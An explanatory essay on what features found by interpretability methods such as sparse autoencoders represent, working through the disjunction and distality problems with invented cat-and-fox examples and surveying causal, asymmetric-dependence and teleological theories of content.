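# What Network Features Represent: The Disjunction Problem and the Indeterminacy of Content

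## What is a feature, and what does it mean to say that it represents something?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the network does well at some task. Nobody decides what any single parameter is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out afterwards by studying the network's internal states as it turns an input into an output. Much of their work consists of picking out internal components, which they call features, and giving them names such as "cat", "Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception".

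Each name amounts to a claim about what the component represents, and it can matter a good deal whether that claim is true. A developer who monitors a "deception" feature wants to know whether its activity means that the model is deceiving someone or only that the model is processing text about deceit. Philosophers have long debated the closely related question of how a brain state comes to be about dogs, say, rather than about horses seen in bad light. Several of their distinctions also apply to networks, but we first need to know what kind of thing a feature is.

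### Activations and directions

A network computes in layers, and each layer consists of units called neurons. For a given input, every neuron takes on a value, its activation. The activations of one layer, in a fixed order, can be read as the coordinates of a point, so a layer with two neurons maps each input to a point on a plane. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so their "activation space" has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the geometry works the same way.

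Imagine a two-neuron layer in an image model, with these (invented) activations:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a cat | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Photo of a car | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Photo of a tree | −8 | 6 | 0 |
| Photo of a fox | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Neither neuron picks out cats, because the first is more active for the car than for the cat, and the second is more active for the tree. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a real neuron with mixed responses, in the vision model Inception v1, that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. An arrow of length one from zero to the point (0.6, 0.8) gives a direction in activation space. We find how far an input lies along this direction by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results, so the cat scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The car and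 the tree both score zero. The direction therefore picks out the cat from the car and the tree, which neither neuron does, but it also gives the fox a score of 3.

If $h(x)$ is the list of activations that input $x$ produces and $\phi$ is the direction, the score is $\phi^{\top}h(x)$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this projection as an approximate measure of how strongly the feature is present. Researchers can also use the direction in an intervention, where they add a multiple of $\phi$ to the activations, let the computation continue, and see what happens to the output.

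The linear representation hypothesis is the working assumption that features are directions, and it has known exceptions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence of directions for the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude of places, but also includes a finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. These exceptions matter little to the problem of what features represent, because the same question arises whether a feature is a direction or a circle.

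### How a feature gets the label "cat"

The directions don't come marked on the network, so somebody has to find them. One widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The recipe in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) has three steps: sample activations, train the SAE on them, and interpret the directions that result. The sum looks like this, in the notation of Bricken and colleagues:

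$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is now the list of activations itself, $b$ is a constant, the $d_i$ are the directions, and $f_i(x)$ is how active direction $i$ is for that input. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and activity, so most of the $f_i$ are zero for any one input. Bricken and colleagues took a small language model with a 512-neuron layer, trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of its activations, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 directions. The dictionary is larger than the layer because networks seem to store more features than they have neurons, in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, or proposed feature.

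A latent starts without a label. To find one, a researcher or a language model collects the inputs that activate the latent most strongly and looks for what they have in common. If those inputs all involve cats, the latent gets the label "cat". Bricken and colleagues also ask researchers to check that changing the latent's value affects later layers in a way that fits the label. The best-known example is a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). Increasing the feature's value made the model more likely to write about the bridge.

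Checks of this kind are good evidence that a component has something to do with bridges or cats, but much weaker evidence of exactly what the connection is. The label summarises the strongest cases, and the person who writes it already has the concept of a cat and naturally uses it. The name tends to leave out whatever else activates the feature less strongly. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether networks are made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

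### Two meanings of "feature"

Part of the trouble is that interpretability researchers use "feature" for two different things, sometimes within one paper, as the philosopher Iwan Williams pointed out in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). Olah and colleagues wrote in their 2020 paper on circuits that weights connect features to one another, which puts features inside the network. They also wrote of neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", which puts features in the picture or in the dog. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues mostly used "feature" for things like the colour red or a dog's snout, but occasionally slipped into describing features as directions.

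Researchers still define "feature" in different ways. In their 2026 surveys, Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space, and Lee and colleagues define it as a concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure in the network. Both definitions are workable, but a reader who moves from one survey to the other without noticing the change will be confused.

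Philosophers of mind distinguish the *vehicle*, the internal state or component that does the representing, from the *content*, which is what it represents. On a street map, the ink is the vehicle and the layout of the streets is the content. A vehicle can have almost nothing in common with its content, as when a direction in a network's activation space represents cats. The least confusing convention is to use "feature" for the vehicle and "the feature's content" for what it represents.

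When researchers guess wrongly about a representation's content, they may conclude that its vehicle doesn't exist. Lee and colleagues recount a 2023 case in which Nanda and colleagues studied a model trained on records of the board game Othello. The model kept track of the board along directions in its activations, but it sorted the stones by player and not by colour. Simple linear classifiers, or probes, fitted to read off whether a stone was black or white were right only 62 to 75% of the time. That result could have suggested that the model had no direction for the state of the board. Probes fitted to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" were 99% accurate.

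### Carrying information and being wrong

Engineers use "representation" generously. In machine learning, as Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe it, the term usually means an internal encoding that helps a model learn and generalise. On the loosest usage, any state that carries information about something represents it, and "information" here has an exact definition. The mutual information between two variables is

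$$I(X, Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X)$ is the average surprise in learning the value of $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the surprise that remains for someone who already knows $Y$. Smoke carries information about fire because seeing smoke makes fire less surprising. The measure is symmetric, so fire carries exactly as much information about smoke.

When people call a feature "cat", they mean more than that it carries information about cats. Suppose that half the images in a collection show cats. A component that fires (becomes active) on all the cats and on nothing else carries one bit of information about whether a cat is there. So does a component that fires on everything *except* cats. If both had the content "cat", the first would always be right and the second always wrong, even though they carry the same information. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, make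 the point with a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image. The wearer reaches left for things that are on the right. The visual system still carries just as much information about where things are, but it seems plain that it has their locations wrong.

A representation must be capable of error. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) contrasts it in this respect with information, which is always true. A map that puts the station on the wrong side of the river still represents the town, but inaccurately. Similarly, a component misrepresents when it fires although its content doesn't apply. Its content therefore can't just be a list of what makes it fire, because it has to separate accurate firings from mistakes.

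A feature also carries information about too many things for information alone to determine what it represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a bit of texture. If carrying information were enough for representation, the cell would represent all three.

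Most philosophers who want something stricter add a condition about use. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the kind of ink at the factory that printed it. Nobody uses that information to find their way, so the map doesn't represent the ink. Yetman also reports three criteria that the philosopher Harding proposed for language models in 2023. A pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information in its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

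Yetman rejects the third criterion. One of the arguments is that a map of Toronto that has only the highways right will still serve a driver who stays on them, so errors in a representation needn't lead to failures. That seems correct, and it is a reason to be cautious about inferring errors from behaviour. But it doesn't show that something can be a representation without being capable of error, since the map is wrong about most of Toronto. Errors in a representation also often help explain failures. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a small network that treats two different inputs as the same and then outputs the wrong label. It is natural to say that the network misrepresented the inputs, and that this is partly why the answer was wrong.

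### A cat feature and its candidate contents

Suppose a model accepts both pictures and text, and an SAE finds a latent in it that fires strongly on photographs of cats. A researcher labels the latent "cat", but further testing shows that it also fires on photographs of some foxes, on drawings of cats, and on the word "cat". This example is invented, but the pattern is not unusual. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a similar case in its title. Both words begin with "coff", so the feature might represent those letters rather than coffee.

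Here are some candidate contents for the cat feature, with what each would imply about the four kinds of firing:

| Candidate content | Cat photo | Fox photo | Cat drawing | Word "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | accurate | error | error | error |
| Cat or fox | accurate | accurate | error | error |
| Cat-shaped thing | accurate | accurate | accurate | error |
| Picture of a cat | accurate | error | accurate | error |
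| The word "cat" | error | error | error | accurate |
| Anything to do with cats | accurate | error | accurate | accurate |
| Any of the four | accurate | accurate | accurate | accurate |

Some entries are open to reasonable objection. For example, the first row counts a photograph as accurate if it shows a real cat, but counts a drawing as an error because there may never have been a cat. The list could also include a certain arrangement of pixels, with two triangles above a rounded outline, or something about the output, such as "the next word is likely to be *cat*".

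The feature fires on all four kinds of input, whichever row is correct. The rows differ only in which of those firings are mistakes, so we can't tell which row is correct just from a record of what makes the feature fire. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after contents of the form "cat *or* fox".

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who doubts the label "cat" might doubt, among other things, that the researcher has found the right vehicle. Candidates include single neurons, directions and nodes in a circuit, all of which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists among the things called features. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only structure that represents refusal, or the whole of it.

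Once we have identified the vehicle, we still need to know what it represents and what makes it represent that. A theory of content would answer the second question. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask what makes a representation one of cats "rather than *dogs* or *cat-shaped things*", and whether the answer lies in the inputs, the outputs, the training examples or the relations to other vehicles.

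The remaining question is what it means when nobody can choose between the candidates. The problem may be *underdetermination*, where one candidate is right but the available evidence doesn't show which. Or it may be *indeterminacy*, where no fact makes one candidate right and its rivals wrong. Whether the number of cats in Rome on the first day of 1500 was odd or even is underdetermined, because it was one or the other but nobody will ever find out which. Hamlet's blood group is indeterminate, because Shakespeare's text doesn't settle it and nothing else could.

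If the cat feature's content is merely underdetermined, it may help to test more foxes and drawings, intervene on the feature, or look at the training data. If the content is indeterminate, a researcher could know every parameter, every training example and the feature's response to every possible input, and several rows of the table would still be equally good. The same question arises for vehicles. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes SAE features as "underdetermined" because they are not a unique way of decomposing a model's activity. Further evidence might single out one decomposition, or there may be no single correct one.

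Indeterminate content is also different from broad content, though the two are easy to confuse. A feature that represents cat-or-fox has a definite content, because its firing is accurate on cats and foxes and mistaken on badgers. If it is indeterminate whether a feature represents cat or cat-or-fox, then there is no fact about whether its firing on a fox is a mistake.

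## Why do the causes of a feature's firing not settle what it represents?

The obvious reason to say that a feature represents cats is that cats make it fire. Philosophers call this kind of view a causal theory of content. They developed such theories to explain what thoughts are about, and one attraction is that causes can determine what something represents when resemblance can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the philosopher Dennis Stampe's example of a photograph of one of two identical twins. The photograph looks equally like both, but it is of Judy, not Trudy, because Judy was in front of the camera.

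Causal theories could also explain content without presupposing it. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) wanted a condition for representation that doesn't mention meaning or intention, because otherwise it would explain one kind of content with another. Causation meets that standard, and it suits neural networks because researchers can record exactly which inputs make a feature fire and how strongly.

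### How error disappears

Fodor thought that some kind of causal theory was the best hope for explaining content, but that the existing versions left no room for error. On the crudest version, a state represents whatever causes it. Since the cause must be present, the state would be accurate every time it occurred. To allow for error, a causal theorist has to choose one kind of cause as the content, say cats, and treat occurrences with any other cause as mistakes (Fodor calls them "wild").

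The trouble is that the correlations favour a different choice. Applied to the cat feature, Fodor's argument goes like this:

1. Cats make the feature fire, and so do some foxes.
2. A feature represents whatever its firing correlates with best.
3. Its firing correlates better with cat-or-fox than with cat, because the firings on foxes now fit too.
4. So the feature represents cat-or-fox.
5. A fox is a cat-or-fox, so the feature makes no mistake when it fires on a fox.

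We can repeat the argument for any other cause. If a few badgers also make the feature fire, then "cat, fox or badger" fits even better, and every apparent mistake becomes evidence that the feature represents something broader.

A theory of content shouldn't rule out disjunctive contents, because some features might really represent cat-or-fox. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, quote Fodor's claim in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a causal theory has to allow both for symbols with disjunctive content and for symbols with a narrower content that are sometimes used falsely. The causes may be the same in both cases. Also, not every firing without a cat is a mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone thinks of a dog on hearing the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" There need be no dog around, but the hearer hasn't mistaken the question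 for a dog.

The ingredients of the problem were already in place a year before Fodor's paper. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines the information in a signal $r$ with a conditional probability. Setting aside what the receiver already knows, $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ when

$$\Pr(s \text{ is } F \mid r) = 1$$

and the probability would be lower without the signal. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes that certain. As Dretske notes, a signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a circle or a square. A feature that sometimes fires on foxes doesn't carry the information "cat" at all, but it may well carry "cat or fox". Roche and Sober credit Dretske with discussing the essence of the disjunction problem that year, before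 it had the name.

Lowering the required probability to 0.9 could let "cat" back in, but it would also let in "cat or fox", which is always at least as likely as "cat". Dretske has other reasons to insist on certainty. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that something is $F$ and that it is $G$, each with a probability of 0.91, without carrying the information that it is both.

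Dretske accounts for error by separating learning from later use of what was learned. A child learns the concept of a bird from examples, with corrections, and then sees an aeroplane and says "bird". The child's internal state developed to carry information about birds, so it misrepresents the aeroplane as a bird. Similarly, if a network's training images included cats but no foxes, we could say that training gave the feature the content "cat" and that its later firings on foxes are errors.

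Fodor objects that there is no principled moment at which learning ends, but his main objection is that a fox would also have made the feature fire if one had turned up during training. So once we include the cases that could have arisen, the correlation that training established was with cat-or-fox. Fodor considers the reply that a teacher would have corrected the response to the fox, and rejects it because the teacher's intentions would then settle the content. This reply may work better for networks, since a training algorithm can change a feature that leads to wrong outputs without intending anything. But anyone who gives this reply has abandoned the idea that correlations settle content, and is appealing instead to what training selects for, as theories of function do.

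### Which link in the chain?

Even if the feature fired only for cats and never for foxes, a series of causes would still lie between the cat and the feature: light reflects off the cat, a camera turns the light into pixel values, and the network turns the pixel values into activations in one layer after another. Each of these steps helps make the feature fire, so a causal theory has to explain why the feature represents the cat and not the pixels. This is called the distality problem.

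On Dretske's definition of information, a state carries information about every link in the causal chain that leads to it. If the sound reaching your ears carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that somebody is pressing the button, then the sound carries that information too. Dretske calls this the xerox principle, because a good copy of a copy still carries what was in the original. The principle is sensible for information, but something else must determine which link a state represents. Considering only good viewing conditions doesn't help either because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a dog seen in good light still produces a retinal image before it produces a thought.

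Roche and Sober distinguish the two problems by time. The disjunction problem is about rival contents at one point in the causal chain, such as cat and cat-or-fox, while the distality problem is about rival contents at earlier and later points. If a theory gets the disjunction problem wrong, a "cat" label is too narrow, but if it gets the distality problem wrong, the feature may represent only an arrangement of pixels or an earlier state of the same network, rather than any animal.

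The distality problem is particularly sharp in neural networks. A network computes each layer's activations from those of the layer before, so there is always some set of earlier-layer states that occur exactly when the feature fires. The set may be messy and uninteresting, but it correlates perfectly with the feature.

### Ten thousand inputs

An invented example shows how these problems conflict. Suppose that 10,000 inputs include 1,000 cats and 500 foxes, and that the feature fires on 900 of the cats, 100 of the foxes and nothing else. Suppose also that a certain pattern in an earlier layer is present for exactly the 1,000 inputs on which the feature fires.

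| Candidate content | Inputs it applies to | Firings among them | Probability of candidate, given firing | Probability of firing, given candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fox | 500 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Cat or fox | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Earlier-layer pattern | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Setting the pattern aside, we could choose the candidate that is most probable when the feature fires. This "most probable candidate" rule selects cat-or-fox, and it can never select cat over cat-or-fox, because every cat is also a cat-or-fox. Or we could choose the candidate that is most likely to make the feature fire. This "most reliable trigger" rule selects cat, because the probability of firing is 0.90 given a cat and 0.67 given a cat-or-fox, so firings on foxes count as mistakes. Engineers who score feature labels call these two probabilities precision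 and recall, respectively. Step 3 of Fodor's argument therefore depends on what "correlates better" means. It holds for the probability of the candidate given firing, but not in general for the probability of firing given the candidate.

The reliable-trigger rule has its own bias, toward narrower contents. A feature's firing rate on cats and foxes together is a weighted average of its rates on cats and on foxes, so it can't be higher than both. The rule therefore never ranks a disjunction above both of its parts, even when the feature does represent cat-or-fox. The rule also favors "cat facing the camera" over "cat" if the feature fires on every cat that faces the camera but misses some other cats.

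If we include the pattern again among the candidates for what the feature represents, the reliable-trigger rule selects it, because the feature fires every time the pattern is present. The rule therefore avoids the disjunction problem but raises the distality problem.

### Roche and Sober's result

Roche and Sober asked whether a better rule could avoid both problems. They studied "purely probabilistic causal" theories, which select a state's content from its possible causes using only the probabilities that connect the state with those causes. They wrote about perceptual beliefs, but their proofs also apply to a feature, provided the probabilities have the same structure.

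The table lists their basic theories, where $B$ means "the feature fires" and $X$ is a candidate content. "Can pass" and "fails" are their verdicts. The last two columns show the results of applying each theory to the invented numbers above.

| Theory | $X$ is the content if and only if | Disjunction problem | Distality problem | Selects, without the pattern | Selects, with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
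| T1 | $\Pr(X \mid B) = 1$ | fails | fails | cat or fox | cat or fox, and pattern |
| T2 | $\Pr(B \mid X) = 1$ | can pass | fails | nothing | pattern |
| T3/T4 | $\Pr(X \mid B) > \Pr(X)$, or equivalently $\Pr(B \mid X) > \Pr(B)$ | can pass | fails | all three | all four |
| T5 | $\Pr(X \mid B)$ is highest | fails | can pass | cat or fox | nothing (a tie) |
| T6 | $\Pr(B \mid X)$ is highest | can pass | fails | cat | pattern |
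| T7 | $\Pr(X \mid B) - \Pr(X)$ is highest | can pass | fails | cat or fox | pattern |
| T8 | $\Pr(B \mid X) - \Pr(B)$ is highest | can pass | fails | cat | pattern |

T5 is the most-probable-candidate rule and T6 is the reliable-trigger rule. T3 and T4 are equivalent, so Roche and Sober count them as one theory. They count T6 and T8 separately, but T8 subtracts the same $\Pr(B)$ from every T6 score, which leaves the ranking unchanged, so the two always agree. Counting them separately doesn't affect Roche and Sober's conclusion.

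A theory "can pass" the disjunction problem if it gives the right answer on at least one set of probabilities, which Roche and Sober stress is a very low bar. T7 can pass, for example, yet it selects cat-or-fox here. Its score for cat-or-fox is the sum of its scores for cat (0.80) and fox (0.05), so cat can score higher only if the score for fox is negative. Foxes would then have to make firing less likely than it is on average, which would be odd for a cause of firing.

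Most of the failures on distality come from a relation called screening-off. The pattern screens off cats from the feature if, once we know whether the pattern is present, learning whether there is a cat tells us nothing more about whether the feature fires. In symbols, with $C$ for the pattern,

$$\Pr(B \mid C \,\&\, X) = \Pr(B \mid C) \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(B \mid \neg C \,\&\, X) = \Pr(B \mid \neg C).$$

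This holds in the example. The feature always fires when the pattern is present and never when it is absent, whatever the animal. It is also what we should generally expect when a cat can affect the feature only by way of the pattern. It follows that

$$\Pr(B \mid X) = \Pr(C \mid X)\Pr(B \mid C) + \Pr(\neg C \mid X)\Pr(B \mid \neg C).$$

The probability of firing given a cat is thus an average of the probability with the pattern and the lower probability without it. Unless every cat produces the pattern, this average is below $\Pr(B \mid C)$, so the pattern makes firing more probable than the cat does. This refutes T2, T6 and T8, and Roche and Sober show that the pattern also does better than the cat under T7. T3/T4 can't exclude the pattern because every link in the chain raises the probability of firing. T1 can't exclude it either, since on their assumptions a firing can't guarantee a cat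 without also guaranteeing the pattern.

Only T5 can solve the distality problem, but under T5 a disjunction is always a better candidate for a feature's content than any of its parts. So none of the basic theories solves both the distality problem and the disjunction problem.

T5's success on distality is of little use for networks. In Roche and Sober's example, the probability of the intended content given the state is about 0.68, and that of the nearest cause is about 0.63, so the state occurs without its nearest cause more than a third of the time. That can't happen if the nearest cause is the full set of earlier-layer states that make the feature fire. We might insist on considering those states one at a time, since many different states can make the same feature fire and each will be rarer than a cat. Roche and Sober discuss a similar suggestion about retinal states. They reply that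 the disjunction of all the retinal states may still be more probable than the cat, and that T5 does not solve the disjunction problem in any case.

Combining theories doesn't help. Roche and Sober construct 120 hybrids that require a candidate to satisfy all of two or more basic theories, and another 120 that require it to satisfy at least one. If "cat" already fails one of the basic theories, requiring it to satisfy others as well can't make it qualify. Hybrids that require only one theory to be satisfied admit every wrong candidate that any of their component theories admits. A few hybrids need their own proofs, but all 240 fail to solve at least one of the two problems.

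### Three ways out

One of the three responses Roche and Sober consider is to weaken each theory, so that it gives only a sufficient condition for content or only a necessary one. A sufficient condition can't rule anything out, so it can't show that the feature does *not* represent cat-or-fox. Necessary conditions can rule candidates out, but they succeed and fail in exactly the same cases as the original theories.

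Another response is to change the measure of association. In the example, Pearson's correlation coefficient correctly ranks cat above cat-or-fox, at about 0.89 to 0.79. But it is 1 for the pattern, and Roche and Sober prove that on their assumptions the nearest cause always has the highest correlation. They also try a theory based on mutual information, which fails for a similar reason. If cats affect the feature only through the pattern, the data processing inequality implies that the feature can't share more information with cats than with the pattern.

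The response that they find promising is to change how the theory measures support. T11, as they call it, selects the candidate with the highest value of

$$\Pr(X \mid B)^2 - \Pr(X)^2.$$

T11 can solve both problems, but Roche and Sober don't claim that it is correct, and they ask why we should square the probabilities rather than cube them. T11 also fails a stricter version of the disjunction problem, in which both causes make the state more likely. The cat feature fits this version because it fires on 20% of foxes but only 10% of all inputs. T11 gives 0.80 to cat, 0.98 to cat-or-fox and 0.99 to the pattern, so it gets both problems wrong in this example. T11 does show that no general proof rules out every purely probabilistic theory. Roche and Sober take this as a reason to keep looking, though it seems a weak reason when the only remaining candidate fails in such an ordinary case.

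Comparing several models doesn't settle what their features represent either. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models come to represent the world in similar ways because they are approximating the same reality. The evidence comes from measuring whether different models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren object that such measures can't distinguish correct representation from error. Two models could agree perfectly because both represent cat-or-fox, or because both represent cat and make the same mistakes about foxes.

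Roche and Sober's proofs also require that the nearest cause screens off the more distant ones. An earlier feature for pointed ears might not screen off the cat if the cat feature also responds to whiskers by another route. A cat could then be a more reliable trigger than pointed ears, and the reliable-trigger rule would correctly select the cat. But the rule also lets us combine ears, whiskers and everything else the feature responds to into one complete pattern, which would again be a more reliable trigger than the cat.

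The result applies only to theories based solely on probabilities and the order of causes. A theory that also includes what a feature is for, or how the laws connecting it with cats and foxes depend on each other, could assign different contents to two features with the same probabilities.

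## Can a theory of content pick out one candidate?

Several theories of content rely on more than probabilities. We can apply each one to the cat feature to see which content it picks out.

### Causes in normal conditions

Dennis Stampe suggested in 1977 that a state represents whatever causes it in normal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with tree rings. Trees grow one ring a year in normal weather, so twelve rings mean that a tree was twelve years old, even though a tree may miss a ring in a terrible year.

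For the cat feature, normal conditions might be sharp, well-lit photographs. If the only foxes that make the feature fire are blurred or half hidden, they don't count, and the feature represents cats. If foxes in plain view make it fire too, we should probably accept a broader content.

Fodor objected in 1984 that "cat in good light" describes the normal cause just as well as "cat" does. He also asked why the content should stay the same when conditions get worse. We could equally say that in good light the feature represents cats and in poor light it represents cats-or-foxes, and then its firings on blurred foxes wouldn't be mistakes.

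It is also unclear which conditions are normal for a network. The training data of a large model may well include blurred photographs, cartoons and foxes, so the obvious definition of normal inputs, as those like the training data, may not exclude these cases. The best reply is that a thing's function determines which conditions are normal for it. The column of mercury in a simple thermometer responds to air pressure as well as temperature, so people could use the same tube to measure either. Which one it measures depends on its function. But if we accept this reply, the theory relies mainly on function, rather than normal conditions, to determine content.

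### Laws that depend on other laws

Fodor's own theory makes no use of functions. It starts from the thought that foxes make the feature fire only because cats do. The feature represents cats, on this theory, if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that cats make the feature fire.
2. If anything else makes it fire, the law connecting that thing with the feature depends on the law about cats, and the law about cats doesn't depend on it in the same way.
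3. This dependence holds at a single time, so it isn't just a matter of which connection came first.

Suppose a feature fires on both cats and foxes. If it stopped firing on cats, it would also stop firing on foxes, but if it stopped firing on foxes, it would still fire on cats. According to the theory of asymmetric dependence, the feature therefore represents cats, and its firings on foxes are mistakes.

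In a network we can ask what this dependence would consist of. Suppose that the cat feature adds up the outputs of two earlier features, one for pointed ears and one for a short muzzle, and fires if the total is at least 1. Cats have both and foxes have only the ears. These (invented) changes to the connections would break one law or another:

| Change | Total for a cat | Total for a fox | What makes the feature fire |
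|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | cats and foxes |
| Remove the ear connection | 1 | 0 | cats |
| Remove both connections | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Make the muzzle connection negative | 0 | 1 | foxes |

If breaking a law means removing connections, Fodor's theory gives the right answer, "cat". We can stop foxes from activating the feature without stopping cats, but stopping cats requires removing both connections, which also stops foxes. If we can also make a connection negative, reversing the muzzle connection stops cats but not foxes, so the feature's response to foxes no longer depends on its response to cats. Preferring the smaller change doesn't restore the right answer, because removing both connections takes two changes and reversing the muzzle connection takes only one. The theory selects "cat" only if we have some independent reason to break laws by removing connections rather than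 reversing them.

The theory also has trouble with causes closer to the feature than the cat itself. If cats evolved to look different, they would no longer make the feature fire, but the old arrangement of ears and muzzle still would. The law about cats therefore depends on the law about the arrangement, so the feature seems to represent the arrangement. Fodor considered this problem for a state with a single sensory route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when a state has many independent routes, there may be no law that all the others depend on, and then the theory gives the state no content.

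Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 1994 that electrodes could make the relevant neurons fire whether or not dogs could make them fire. This is a far-fetched way to cause a thought, but researchers routinely do the equivalent when they steer a language model by setting a feature's value directly. Fodor could perhaps reply that only causes that act through the model's inputs count toward a feature's content. That restriction is easier to state for a network than for a brain, because a network has a definite input layer.

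Other critics suspect that the theory takes meaning for granted. Saying that foxes make the feature fire only because the network mistakes them for cats assumes that the feature already represents cats. We can avoid that assumption by saying that training on cats created the feature and foxes happen to have similar ears. But this explanation is about the past, so the third condition excludes it. Fodor needs that condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs, where a bell causes salivation only because food did so first. Without it, the theory would wrongly imply that the dogs' saliva represents food.

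### What a state is for

Theories of function do take a thing's history into account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), defenders of these theories usually define a thing's function as what things of its kind did that led to their selection. A heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood. A damaged heart that can't pump blood still has that function. Similarly, a state could have the function of indicating cats and still sometimes fire in response to a fox.

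Dretske adopted this idea in 1986, but he noticed a difficulty. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the magnets are supposed to indicate. It is a mistake if they are supposed to indicate where the oxygen-free sediment is, but not if they are supposed to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection doesn't decide between these descriptions, because the magnets helped the bacteria find the sediment by responding to the field.

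Even if the bacteria had a second sensor that responded to darkness, their internal state might represent "magnetic north or darkness" rather than the sediment. Dretske's solution was to require that the creature be able to learn any number of new signs of the same thing. There would then be no fixed list of signs for the state to represent, and its causes would have only the sediment in common.

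This requirement gave a new role to the learning period, which Dretske had already used to explain error. In Stich's summary of Dretske's account of conditioning, a state comes to cause a movement because it indicates something, and indicating that thing then becomes its function. During training, a network could acquire new routes from cats to the cat feature, such as through tails or whiskers. But once training ends and the parameters stay fixed, the set of pixel patterns that make the feature fire is also fixed, though enormous. We would have to say that what the network used to be able to learn determined the feature's content. The requirement also seems to exclude innate perceptual states, and philosophers disagree about whether it solves the distality problem even for creatures that learn.

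### The frog's three candidates

The best-known test case for theories of function is a frog. When something small and dark moves across its field of view, an internal state makes the frog shoot out its tongue. The thing is often a fly, which the frog eats, but the frog will also snap at a pellet. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, compares three candidates for what the state represents, and they differ over which snaps are mistakes:

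| Candidate content | Fly | Edible beetle | Pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | accurate | error | error |
| Frog food | accurate | accurate | error |
| Small dark moving thing | accurate | accurate | accurate |

An appeal to selection excludes some contents. Snapping at pellets never helped the frog's ancestors, so the state doesn't have the function of indicating "fly or pellet". However, Fodor pointed out that if flies and small dark moving things always went together in the frog's environment, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. Even if they didn't always go together, both were involved in the frog's success. As Bergman describes it, the frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and flies in order to track food.

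The frog's state would be accurate more often if it represented "small dark moving thing" than if it represented "food", because a small, dark, moving thing is more likely than food to be present when the state occurs. But an accurate state is more useful to the frog if it represents food.

Ruth Millikan argues that the frog's state represents food. She distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer, the system that responds to it. *Teleosemantics* uses the example of monkeys that run up trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The calls represent leopards and eagles, respectively, because those are the predators that the responses help the monkeys survive. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the prey-catching system is the consumer. For Millikan, the state's content is what it had to correspond to, on the occasions that mattered for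 selection, for the consumer to do its job in the usual way. The prey-catching system's job was to feed the frog, and it did this when the state corresponded to food. This also rules out the image on the frog's retina as the content, since catching prey doesn't feed the frog by matching a retinal image.

Critics worry that this rule makes the content too specific. A fly that carried a disease didn't help the frog, and neither did a healthy fly with a hungry crow standing next to it. So perhaps the state represents "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the state could have this content only if the visual system were sensitive to something that carried information about infections and crows, and it isn't. Manolo Martínez argues that it is, in the relevant sense. Even if Millikan is right, her reply gives the producer a role in determining the content, so it is reasonable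 to ask why that role shouldn't be larger.

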